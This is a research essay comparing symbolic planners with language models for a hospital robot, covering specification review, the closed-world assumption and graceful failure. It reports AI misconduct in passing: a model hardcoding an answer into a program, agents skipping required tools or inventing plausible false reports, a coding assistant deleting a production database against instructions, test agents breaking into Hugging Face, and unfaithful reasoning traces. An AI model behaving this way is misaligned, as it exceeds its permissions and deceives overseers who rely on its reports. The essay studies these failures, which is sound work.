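Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, provide the best evidence on expert review. They had language models write specifications for programming problems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each specification contains a postcondition P, which defines a correct output, and an executable version C, which a computer can run on test cases. A theorem connects the two:

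For every valid input x and every output y, P(x, y) holds exactly when C(x, y) holds.

The English description of the problem does not appear in this theorem. Suppose someone reads "keep the medicine cold until delivery" as "the medicine must be cold at pick-up". P then requires cold at pick-up and C tests for it, so the theorem is true even though P is wrong. To prove that P matches the English sentence, someone would first have to write the sentence in formal language, and could misread it in the same way. The same limit applies to a planner's certificates.

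A team member with Lean experience compared 300 problems with their descriptions, one component at a time. All 300 had already passed their test cases and a check by language models. The reviewer found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more, for a total of 22, or 7.3%. Some of the errors were in the programs, not the specifications. But the team found nine specification errors only in the review, after it had already proved the wrong statements.

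The proof attempts also exposed two specification errors that the reviewer had missed. One was in a clause of the form "for all i, i < n → A ↔ B". A reader will probably take this to mean that A and B agree at every position i below n, but Lean groups it as "(i < n → A) ↔ B". At positions from n onwards, the part in brackets is automatically true, so B has to be true there as well. The postcondition therefore rejected every output, although it looked correct.

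Proof attempts exposed five specification errors in total. The reviewer caught three and missed these two, which gives a rough idea of how much the review overlooked. Five cases are too few for an estimate, and errors of this sort may be unusually hard to see. But the review conditions were good. The reviewer had a list of questions for each component, and could record an error only with a test case that exposed it and a corrected file. That requirement should reduce affirmation bias because it makes the reviewer look for failures. The true share of faulty problems is probably somewhat above 7.3%.

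### Who has the final say when the model writes the file?

If a language model writes the specification, it can change the plan without ever disagreeing with the planner. In the hospital, it would only have to leave out the fact that the antibiotics need cold. How much it can decide in this way depends on how much it writes:

| What the model writes | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
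| The problem file, as in LLM+P | Objects, starting facts and goal |
| Both files, as in *PDDLCoder* | Also what each action requires and does |
| A program that contains the answer | The plan itself |

Amonkar and colleagues observed the last case when they asked DeepSeek-R1 for a program that would find a travel itinerary. In one example, the model worked out an itinerary itself and wrote it into the program, which contained no constraints or search and just returned that itinerary. Nobody could have verified the answer by reading the program, even if it was right.

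This case is extreme, but part of the planner's authority returns to the model whenever the model writes part of the specification. The planner still guarantees that the steps follow from the file, so it keeps something like a veto over inconsistent plans. The model has a large say in what counts as consistent. (The same is true when a model turns a written policy into a gate.)

A2 is still true in that case, but it supports less, because the error comes from the model's learned parameters, which, according to A3, nobody can read or edit in that way.

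### Does a reviewer have to catch an error only once?

A defender of the planner can reply that individual reviews don't need to be very reliable, because many people read a specification while it is in use and only one of them has to catch the error. If each reviewer finds a given error with probability p, the chance that n independent reviewers all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.6, three reviewers would all miss the error about 6% of the time.

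This argument works well for a domain file that a hospital uses for years, but poorly for a problem file that a model writes for a single delivery, because that file gets at most one review before the robot acts. The argument also requires the reviews to be independent. Affirmation bias and suggestive names push all readers toward the same interpretation, so three pharmacists who read `in-cool-pack` may well make the same assumption.

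The reply is stronger if the reviewers combine methods that miss different errors. Tests compare a specification with answers that somebody worked out separately. Wang, Yuan and colleagues used tests and language-model judges to decide which specifications to accept. With four attempts at each of 300 problems, Claude Opus 5 passed on 244 and Kimi-K3 on 251. Two expert reviewers then examined 100 accepted specifications from the team's own specially trained models and found 90 correct. The other ten all left out a restriction on the input, such as a guarantee that the answer fits into 32 bits. Randomly chosen test inputs rarely come near such limits.

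Counterexamples can also reveal a missing rule. An engineer could ask the planner for any plan in which the antibiotics travel without a cool pack, and finding one would prove that the rule was missing. The engineer would first have to think of keeping the antibiotics cold, whereas a simulator can expose errors that nobody thought to look for. Gong and colleagues ran each plan in a simulated building and returned the error message to the model, and o3-mini repaired most of its errors. They could also trace each failed plan to the PDDL that produced it, which supports A2's claim about correction. But the faulty door rules passed through this same process because no run had exposed them.

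In back-translation, a program or a model turns the formal rule back into English so that a reader can compare it with the request. Greenman's participants made many mistakes when translating English into temporal logic but did well when translating temporal logic into English, which is encouraging. But a language model doing this may describe what the rule was meant to achieve rather than what it requires. When Hu and colleagues had a language model look for errors in action rules, its judgments barely agreed with those of human reviewers (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so that figure may be out of date.

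The evidence supports the reply when people keep a specification for a long time, test it against known answers and have an expert read it. It gives little support when a model writes a new file for each request. Omissions seem especially likely to pass review. They account for most of the errors in *TEXT2WORLD*, the seven faulty door rules, and all ten errors in the accepted Lean specifications. Scheduling is an exception, perhaps because a meeting request states its constraints outright and the model only has to copy them correctly. A hospital's rules depend partly on things that nobody has said, so the file has no line about them for a reviewer to check.

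## What does a planner do when its specification does not fit the world?

Better reviews would find more of the missing rules, but no review can find all of them, because no list of an action's preconditions is ever complete. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, encountered this difficulty, known as the qualification problem, while trying to express common sense in logic. A rule for crossing a river by rowboat has to require oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy observes that such conditions soon make the rule almost impossible to apply, yet anyone can still think of another, such as that the boat must not leak or be swallowed by a sea monster.

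The problem strongly supports premise R1, that every specification leaves some situations off-specification. Even if the hospital's engineer added locked doors, broken lifts and wet paint to the robot's driving rule, the rule would still not cover a burst pipe.

### What the file omits counts as false

People assume that a boat will work unless something prevents it. McCarthy wanted programs to do the same, by supposing that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. This is safe in a river-crossing puzzle, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions, but it is a guess at a real river, and learning that the boat leaks would prove it wrong.

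Planners usually rely on a simpler rule, the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact not stated as false. That is why the unmarked vaccine counted as not needing cold. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of an airline database: if it has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, the flight is assumed not to exist. Leaving out false facts saves a lot of writing, since they usually far outnumber true ones. But Reiter stressed that the assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline can know all its flights because it decides which ones exist, but a hospital may not know about every flooded corridor.

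The first PDDL manual (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998, *PDDL*) adopts the closed-world assumption (anything not stated is false) unless a domain file declares an "open world". It also assumes that facts persist until an action changes them, so if a corridor was dry when somebody wrote the file, the planner keeps treating it as dry. Designers who don't know all of an action's preconditions can set a flag that restricts the action to prepared procedures. This is safer, but the planner can no longer combine that action freely with others to deal with a new task.

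As with the cool packs, the wording of a rule determines which way the assumption fails. If nobody records anything about water, the precondition `(not (flooded ?c))` lets the robot enter a corridor, while `(dry ?c)` keeps it out. An engineer who never thought of water would write neither precondition, so the planner would not check for flooding.

### Brittle experts

This complaint is older than PDDL. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, often as if-then rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, calls them "brittle", meaning they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually don't recognise their own limits.

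MYCIN, for example, advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Within that scope, it did about as well as experts in bacterial diseases. When a user entered a bacterium discovered after MYCIN was finished, it returned "unrecognized response", so the error was obvious. But when a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, tests and antibiotics, but did not represent illness or death.

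McCarthy thought a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN worked reasonably well as long as its user had the common sense it lacked, but a robot that carries out its planner's output without asking anyone has no user to supply that common sense.

### The flooded corridor

Suppose a pipe bursts and floods the corridor between the pharmacy and ward B. A longer route through the east wing is dry. The outcome depends on what the planner's file contains:

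| What the file contains | What the planner returns | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The flood, but no route through the east wing | No plan | Waits in the pharmacy |
| The corridor as it was yesterday, and no other route | The usual three steps | Drives into the water |
| The flood and both routes, with an old rule that bars robots from the east wing | No plan | Waits in the pharmacy |

In the first case, the planner's report is correct given the file but wrong about the building, which has a safe route. The error is easy to notice, and a pharmacist who sees the report can carry the antibiotics to the ward.

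The second case is the same problem as the locked door, but it does more damage. The error goes undetected until the robot is standing in water, holding the antibiotics.

In the third case, an engineer barred robots from the east wing while builders were working there, and nobody deleted the rule after they left. The pharmacist gets the same "no plan" message as in the first case, and can't tell whether a route is missing or merely forbidden. The outcome could be worse if nobody had recorded the flood, because the old rule would then leave the flooded corridor as the planner's only option.

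Driving into the water is not a graceful failure, because the harm is large and the planner gives no signal. A planner that stops, as in the two refusals, does give a signal, but it fails gracefully only if staff respond in time. How long they have depends on the patient. Waiting half an hour for painkillers is unpleasant, but the same wait for antibiotics could be dangerous for someone with sepsis.

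In a small student project, *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) produced a loud and a silent failure with the planner Fast Downward. They first deleted the action that starts a microwave and asked for hot soup. The planner correctly reported that no plan existed, but gave no reason. They then asked for an open beer on the table. The planner returned a valid seven-step plan that left the fridge open, because the goal didn't mention the fridge door and closing it would have added a step.

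### When the goal uses a different word

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model revise its plan in response to VAL's reports, as LLM-Modulo does, but it also keeps several candidate plans and favours those that run further before failing. A valid plan scores 1. An invalid plan of n actions, of which k run before the first failure, scores 0.1 + 0.7 × k/n, so a ten-step plan that fails after three steps scores 0.31.

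They compared this system with Fast Downward on Blocksworld and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating food and putting it away. When the goal used the same vocabulary as the action rules and the file described the whole scene, Fast Downward solved all 134 ALFWorld tasks. It also solved every task in three versions of Blocksworld. Two of these replaced the usual names with misleading words or gibberish, which doesn't affect a planner as long as the names match.

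EvoPlan was no better on these tasks and often worse. With the model Qwen3-32B, it solved 90.3% of the ALFWorld tasks and 74% of the Blocksworld tasks with misleading names. (A simpler loop of GPT-5.5 and VAL did match Fast Downward on ALFWorld.)

The order reversed when the goal and the rules used different words for the same thing, such as "hot" and "heated":

| Tasks with mismatched words | Fast Downward | EvoPlan, across three models |
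|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 97–98.5% |
| Blocksworld | 0% | 98–100% |

Fast Downward's 44% success rate came entirely from the 59 ALFWorld tasks whose goals used only words from the rules. It solved all of those and none of the 75 that involved heating, cleaning or cooling. Nukapotula and colleagues describe the failure as "complete rather than gradual". No action could make "heated" true, so those tasks had no solution as written.

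The language model's decisive contribution was a list, produced in one call, that paired each unfamiliar word in the goal with a word from the rules. A program then substituted the words before VAL checked any plan. The planner, Fast Downward, ran without this list. With it, Fast Downward would probably have solved most of the remaining tasks, since they would then have resembled the ones it always solved. The experiment is good evidence that a planner may need its goals translated into the words its rules use, but weak evidence that a language model should replace the planner.

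This mismatch is also narrow. The action rules were right about the simulated world, but two parts of the specification conflicted with each other. A flooded corridor puts the specification in conflict with the building, which a dictionary cannot repair. These failures also do not support premise R2, which concerns plans that are valid by the rules but wrong in fact, because the planner returned no plan.

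The dictionary could introduce errors that VAL would not detect. If it paired "chilled" with "clean", VAL would accept a plan that washed the lettuce instead of chilling it. Such errors must have been rare, because the ALFWorld simulator checked success separately and would have exposed most of them.

### Tasks with no matching action

In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) tested a wider gap between specification and world. Their system repeatedly uses a symbolic planner to look for a complete plan. When it finds none, a language model proposes the next action, and a program checks that action's preconditions and tries to satisfy any that are unmet.

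On ALFWorld, the symbolic planner supplied 77–81% of the actions. The researchers then wrote 16 harder tasks, such as "Cook an egg" and "Rinse off the pan", and provided no action for cooking or rinsing. To rinse the pan, the robot had to work out that it could put it under a running tap. On these tasks, the planner's share of the actions fell to 1.6–6.4%.

The written rules were still useful on these tasks. GPT-4o alone completed 5 of the 16, compared with 12 when the program checked its actions and 15 with the full system. On a real four-legged robot, the full system completed all ten tasks, while the language model alone completed five and the symbolic planner alone completed three. In one of those tasks, the robot had to ask a person about a bag, and the person wanted a drink in exchange, which nobody could have written into a domain file beforehand.

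The samples are small and the models are old, so the exact figures matter little. But the results suggest that a planner stops being able to choose actions before its rules stop being able to catch bad ones. That favours letting the formal part of the system veto actions rather than choose them.

### Can the robot notice and recover?

Defenders of planners can object that the flooded corridor example is unfair, because no sensible engineer would let a robot follow a plan blindly. They can point to four main remedies.

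**Execution monitoring** compares what the sensors measure with what the plan requires, and stops the robot when the two differ. With a water sensor, the robot would detect the flood and stop. The monitor built by Nukapotula and colleagues checks each planned path before the robot moves and keeps measuring while it drives. It uses limits, such as keeping at least 0.48 metres from obstacles, learned from recordings of robots that people steered.

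But a monitor detects only what it was designed to measure. In four simulated runs, people stood in the robot's way and the learned monitor registered no violation. One of its main measures is the time until a collision, which stays long when the person isn't moving. A simpler monitor that measured distance did trigger. To catch the spoiled antibiotics, a monitor would have needed a thermometer, and an engineer who thought to fit one would probably have written the temperature rule too.

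**Replanning** begins after a monitor has stopped the robot. The system records the failure in the task file and runs the planner again. In the same four runs, the system removed the obstructed stretch of the route, and Fast Downward typically returned a new plan in about 0.1 seconds. One attempt timed out after 45 seconds because the revised task had no solution. In the hospital, a robot that stopped at the water's edge could delete the corridor from its file and go through the east wing, if the file included that route and no old rule barred it.

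A new plan can still fail for reasons that the specification leaves out. Nukapotula and colleagues sent a simulated robot to find objects, and it completed seven of ten trials. All the plans were valid, but in the three failed trials the navigation software could not carry them out from where the robot stood. Replanning also requires a visible failure. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) that a plan may run to the end even though the model was wrong about an object or an action's effect.

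In **planning under uncertainty**, the planner tries to account for surprises before they happen. It assigns a probability p to the corridor being flooded, rather than assuming it is dry, and considers whether to look first. Suppose looking takes two minutes and driving into the water does as much harm as a 1,000-minute delay. If a look reliably reveals a flood and the detour is short, looking is worthwhile whenever p × 1,000 > 2, or p > 0.2%.

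The calculation works only if somebody has listed floods among the possibilities, because otherwise the planner has no p to compare with 0.2%. McCarthy made this objection to the idea that probabilities could solve the qualification problem. People settle on the normal interpretation, without bridges or sea monsters, before they consider the alternatives or their probabilities.

Xiao and colleagues have a language model extend the list with hypotheses such as "there may be a plate in the fridge", each with a condition for testing it (the robot must be at the fridge, with the door open). The planner then includes the tests in its plan, and a model that can interpret images judges the results. This lets a robot search for missing objects or find out what a button does. But the system chooses what to test by comparing the goal with the information the robot already has. The goal "antibiotics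 in ward B" contains nothing unfamiliar, and the file shows a way to get there, so the system would probably not test anything about water.

**Automatic model repair** changes the specification itself. In the microwave example, Bachner and Gamliel gave the unsolvable task to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which proposed adding the missing action. *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (Babu, Schillinger and Asfour, 2025) divides the work among several language-model agents. If a user asks for the blue block to be placed on the red one and the domain file has no colours, the agent that writes the goal flags the need for a new predicate. Other agents then update the domain file and the starting facts.

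Both repairs begin with a visible problem, either a task with no solution or a goal with no matching vocabulary. When a valid plan leads through a flooded corridor, neither problem appears. Bachner and Gamliel partly address this by having the model review successful plans too. In the beer example, it suggested closing the fridge. They also showed that when this suggestion was added to the specification as an optional goal, the classical planners closed the fridge. That makes the correction easy to inspect, but a single example can't show how often a model would notice such problems.

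Repair also carries a risk that the other remedies mostly avoid. When the planner finds no route to ward B, a language model asked to fix the file might delete the rule about the east wing. If the builders have left, the deletion is correct and the antibiotics arrive. If they are still there, the planner will no longer report a failure and will instead return a valid plan that sends the robot through a building site. The file alone can't show whether the builders have left, so a person or a sensor has to check the east wing.

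## Do language models fail more gracefully?

Suppose the language model, not the planner, decides what the robot does at the flooded corridor. The camera shows water on the floor. The model has learned from its training text that water damages electronics, that hospitals usually have more than one corridor, and that a pharmacist can carry a box. It could send the robot through the east wing or ask someone for help, even though nobody wrote a rule about water.

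The strongest form of the robustness argument is that a language model brings background knowledge that no specification contains. It can also interpret a request by its purpose. For example, "antibiotics in ward B" means that a patient needs usable medicine, so a box on the floor inside the door won't do. When neither helps, the model can improvise or ask. Some of the earlier evidence is consistent with this argument. A language model matched "hot" with "heated" when Fast Downward had no plan, and another worked out how to rinse a pan without a rinsing action.

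Premise R3 needs more than a few such cases. It holds that off-specification, a model more often acts acceptably or fails gracefully, which amounts to three claims that experiments can test:

- The model still reaches an acceptable outcome.
- The model notices that something is wrong, and shows it by stopping, asking or raising an alarm.
- The model's errors stay small.

A robot can reach an acceptable outcome without noticing a problem, and it can notice a problem and still make a large error. For example, it might drive through shallow water unaware and deliver the antibiotics, or it might notice the water and make the larger mistake of taking the stairs instead.

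R3 also compares models with planners, but most of the experiments test models alone. They still allow a rough comparison of how well each notices wrong facts, because a planner without a monitor treats every fact in its file as true. A model can therefore overlook many wrong facts and still do better than such a planner, though it might not do better than a planner with a cheap sensor.

### Acceptable outcomes

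*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* tests a small departure from familiar tasks. Annotators added one sentence to each of 100 block-stacking problems and 100 problems about finding a coin in a house. One sentence required the yellow block to move immediately after the red one. These additions often halved the share of correct plans, whether the model planned directly or wrote a formal specification for a solver. Even Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model tested, dropped by around 30%.

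The annotators also replaced the usual names in the block-stacking problems with nonsense. Models that planned directly did far worse even without the extra sentence, which suggests that they partly relied on having seen the puzzle before. Models that wrote formal specifications coped with the nonsense names, but adding the extra sentence as well cut their performance by at least two thirds.

These results are only indirect evidence about R3, because the models were given the new rule in their instructions and some of the rules made the puzzle itself harder. They are still a reason not to assume that a model that plans well in the usual situation will also plan well in an unusual one. They aren't evidence for the planner either, since it can't follow a new rule until somebody formalizes it.

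Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, changed the environment instead of the instructions. They tested agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as a map service or a unit converter. They identified the faults people report most often in 57,240 discussion threads about real tools, then ran two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks with and without such faults. The faults cut the average score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one, though the margin of error is wide and both models belong to one family.

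Scores fell by 19% on a unit-conversion task and by 97% on one that needed live data about games. In one run, the agent could not access a tool for finding academic conferences, so it answered from memory and scored 9.4. In another, it mixed the fruit data it could retrieve with what it remembered, and scored 1.9. From such cases, Iannillo and colleagues conclude that performance degrades gracefully or not at all on general-knowledge tasks, but catastrophically on tasks that use specialised tools.

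A hospital robot needs both general knowledge and knowledge of its own hospital. Training can give a language model the fact that water damages electronics, but not that ward B locks its side entrance at eight or that builders are still in the east wing. If the model has no working source for such local facts, this study gives little reason to expect it to fail gracefully.

However, the scores are not a very good measure of how gracefully an agent fails. One agent admitted that it couldn't reach the map service and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero. Another converted units from memory without calling the required tool, and it scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. A user would have had no hint of this, so an overseer might well prefer the first agent.

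Stronger models have done better when faults don't last. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 research and file-handling tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. When they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. Retrying probably often worked, whereas over 90% of the faults in Iannillo and colleagues' mix were permanent. Many models were more sensitive to rewording the instructions without changing their meaning than to these faults, which is some evidence against the idea that models respond to the intention behind the words.

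Background knowledge also has a drawback when a model uses it to fill gaps. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid the connections between rooms from three models. Cautious agents planned only with what they had seen, while bold agents assumed the missing connections and planned all the way to the goal. Both solved similar shares of the problems. When the bold agents received accurate statistics, such as how often one room lies west of another (83% of the time in one case), they needed around 40% fewer calls to the model than the cautious ones. But they usually made more failed attempts, and when they wrote PDDL they treated likely connections almost as facts.

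A failed attempt in that simulation can simply be repeated, but in the hospital it could mean that the robot has driven into the water because the model assumed the corridor was dry, as corridors usually are. A model that writes this assumption into the task file as "the corridor is dry" also recreates the planner's problem, since the planner can't distinguish an assumption from an observation.

### Noticing a wrong value

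A planner's most dangerous errors come from false facts that look normal. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave language models the same sort of difficulty. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, including file storage, travel booking and vehicle control. Six models attempted them in 1,920 trials, some without a fault and the rest with one of four:

- The tool timed out.
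- The tool disappeared.
- The tool rejected a call as if somebody had renamed one of its parameters.
- The tool returned a plausible but wrong value, for instance a number that was off by 20 to 60%, or a list with an item missing.

Each fault occurred once, and the tools otherwise worked normally, except that a tool that had disappeared stayed unavailable to the plan that needed it. Kraishan analysed the 1,694 trials that had run as intended. A separate language model read what the agent wrote after the fault and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This model wasn't told whether there had been a fault, and its judgments matched a human coder's in 86% of a sample.

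| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Agent reached the same end state as in a run without faults |
|---|---|---|
| Worked normally | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Disappeared | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Rejected a parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Returned a wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The agents noticed the three faults that came with an error message 91.3% of the time. The rate hardly differed between the three, so the agents seem to have reacted to the message itself. A wrong value came with no message, so to notice it they had to compare it with what they already knew, for instance that a fuel tank can't hold more than its capacity.

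A planner would have used the wrong values, whereas the agents reported a problem in 58.8% of these cases. But they also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a wrong value. If false alarms were equally common when the value was wrong, the agents detected only about 44% of the wrong values.

False alarms matter even more when wrong values are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 readings in the hospital are wrong. At these rates, the model would flag about 3 of the 5 wrong readings and about 25 of the 95 correct ones. Staff would investigate 28 alarms to find 3 wrong readings, and would probably soon stop investigating.

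The last column of the table shows that agents reached the usual end state about as often with a wrong value as without a fault. Kraishan warns against concluding from this that wrong values do little harm. The end state records only what an agent did to the system, and many wrong values affected only what it told the user.

Three of the six models were reasoning variants, which work through a problem at length before answering. Compared with their standard counterparts, they noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about equally often. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that a robot that readily changes course may not have understood what is wrong.

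The models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, none among the strongest of late 2026. But larger models have not clearly done better. In *RITE (2026)*, a test of shopping agents, Claude Opus 4.8 detected 58% of explicit tool errors and 34% of silent ones, and GPT-5.5 detected 59% and 28%. These rates are lower than Kraishan's, but the tasks and definitions of detection differ, so the comparison doesn't show that stronger models detect fewer errors.

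Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a much larger effect on outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of their tasks when the tools worked and about 6% when a tool silently returned a wrong result. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71% to between 7% and 9%. In these tasks, an agent usually had to retry the tool or switch to another to succeed, so it could hardly recover from an error it had missed. Among the study's six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-percentage-point gain in ordinary task success but only a 5-point gain in recovery from faults.

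Instructions that warned that tools might fail and described ways to recover helped. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 25–28% of the tasks with silent errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 34–43%. Kraishan had found that a single line asking two Claude models to check each result made no measurable difference. A more detailed warning may be necessary, but designers can write one only if they expect this general kind of trouble, which weakens the claim that the model copes with what they did not foresee.

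Language models also don't always use what they notice. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents discovered the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. Some agents may have had a good reason to ignore the solution, if they regarded it as off limits. But Engländer argues that agents look for the information they expect and rarely change strategy when surprised. A robot controlled by such an agent could read the notice "Closed for cleaning until noon" and still drive to the door.

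The best models of autumn 2026 have had some clear successes. *Era by Eon (2026)* tested agents on questions about hidden company knowledge, one of which involved conflicting amounts. Claude Fable 5.1 answered that question correctly in all six of its runs, while the other agents together answered it correctly once in 30 runs. In one of the two programs used to run Fable, it was correct in 18 of 24 runs across all questions, and all six failures were on the same two questions. These results are good evidence that a frontier model can resolve a contradiction that most others can't. They are weaker evidence that it can handle a false fact that nothing contradicts, such as when the hospital's only map shows a wet corridor as dry.

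A model can also signal trouble by reporting low confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence matches their success rates better than earlier models' did. For an overseer, it matters more whether confidence is lower on the tasks that fail. A model that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks to check. Newer models had generally become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures in customer service, but not on the research tasks, where some of the latest had become worse.

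### Asking instead of guessing

A robot that asks a pharmacist about the flood doesn't need to know the answer itself. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right (2026)* summarises a growing body of research in which agents perform worse when instructions are missing and recover part of the loss when they can ask questions.

Models differ widely in how often they use that chance. *Coding Agents Are Guessing (2026)* gave agents incomplete instructions for managing computer systems. Claude Haiku asked the user in 38–45% of runs, depending on the software around it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% and acted without asking in 83%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs with one program and 11% with another, perhaps because the first offered a dedicated tool for asking.

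So "it can ask" applies to a system designed for asking, with a model that tends to ask. Engineers can give a planner a similar ability by making it call the pharmacy whenever it finds no plan. Unlike the planner, a language model can ask before anything has failed, and about something no rule mentions. But it still has to detect that something may be missing, and the experiments with wrong values show how often it doesn't.

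### How large the errors get

The third claim has the least evidence. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents in customer-service tasks changed records without authority, charged wrong amounts, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of a policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common were wrong charges and refunds.

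They combine how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the result is:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

A mild violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a severe one 1. Suppose one robot leaves a box at the wrong desk in 4% of deliveries, which is mild, and another injures someone in 1%, which is severe. Both score 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25 and 1 − 0.01 × 1), but no hospital would consider them equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters in a similar way.

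The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems (2026)* describes this pattern as common among agents, with most failures benign but some catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

A model's typical error is therefore small, but R3 also requires its worst errors to be small. The experiment used 26 customer-service tasks and had a language model judge severity, so it could easily have missed an error that occurs once in 10,000 deliveries. It also doesn't show that a planner's errors are larger. A planner can choose only from the actions in its specification, which limits some kinds of damage, but "drive" is one of those actions, so the robot can still drive into water.

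### Twenty-two silent incidents

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied faults that arose in a working system rather than faults chosen in advance for an experiment. The system was a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner messages. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The longest had lasted 60 days.

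Wu classes four of the incidents as "fail-plausible", meaning the system turned an internal problem into a believable false report. In the first, a malformed character made a request fail, and a language model received the error messages in place of notes. The model wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. In another, a system alert entered the chat history. When the owner later asked about something else, the model replied with invented instructions for changing the computer's privacy settings. A third message announced a software release that never happened.

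The fourth incident came from an ordinary script rather than a model. After a language-model call failed, the script output leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded the job as a success. Carelessly written programs with fixed rules can evidently produce false reassurance too, but a language model can do it in fluent prose and with material that nobody planned for.

This is the opposite of graceful failure. When a planner relies on a false fact, the overseer gets no signal, but in the Hugging Face case the owner got one that pointed to a crisis somewhere else. If the hospital's model did this, it might blame a late delivery on a busy lift that it had made up, and nobody would look for the flood.

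A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, for instance because a digest seemed shallow. The system's 4,286 software tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught at once was not counted as silent.

A study of a single system can show that such failures happen and trace how they arise, but not how common they are elsewhere. The owner was unusually attentive, which may have raised the 70%. Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The system mainly ran on Qwen3 models, which were weaker than the best available. The list also leaves out any failures that nobody has discovered.

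The system also had 827 fixed checks on its configuration and behaviour. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them. They would have given a partial warning of two, and in 12 cases they did not cover the relevant kind of problem at all. Wu also found that the checks added after each incident would at least largely prevent the same kind of failure from recurring in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

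The first result supports R1, since the designers' rules missed every new problem. The second supports the case for auditability, because once people had found these problems, they could turn most of them into checks, even in a system that ran on language models.

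## Can a language model's errors be audited and corrected too?

Wu's new checks applied to the system around the language model, not to the model itself. If premise A3 is right, overseers probably can't do much better, because a model's errors come from learned parameters that nobody can read or edit like a specification.

Suppose the hospital lets the language model decide, and the robot drives into the flooded corridor even though its camera showed the water. The engineer would like to rerun the case, find the cause, correct it and confirm that the correction lasts, which worked for the spoiled antibiotics.

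### Running the case again

A planner returns the same plan each time it runs with the same files and settings. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the robot may take the east wing on the second run. The engineer can turn the randomness down, or run the case 100 times and count the failures. If the robot enters the water in 30 of those runs, the engineer doesn't yet know why, but can check whether the count falls after the correction.

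Both methods work only if the model is still available. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's statement that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI's own researchers reportedly couldn't either. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, but they couldn't change one detail and see whether that model would act differently. A hospital can keep its planner's files for decades, but if it rents a language model, the supplier may retire that version before anyone investigates.

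### Does the written reasoning give the cause?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The robot's log might contain the sentence "The water looks shallow, and the patient needs the antibiotics urgently." If that is why the robot drove on, the engineer knows what to correct. But the real cause could be something missing from the log, such as a record of 20 earlier deliveries through the same corridor.

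*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning that the model actually used. Researchers can't easily observe that reasoning, so they often plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer:

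Faithfulness = cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ cases in which the hint changed the answer

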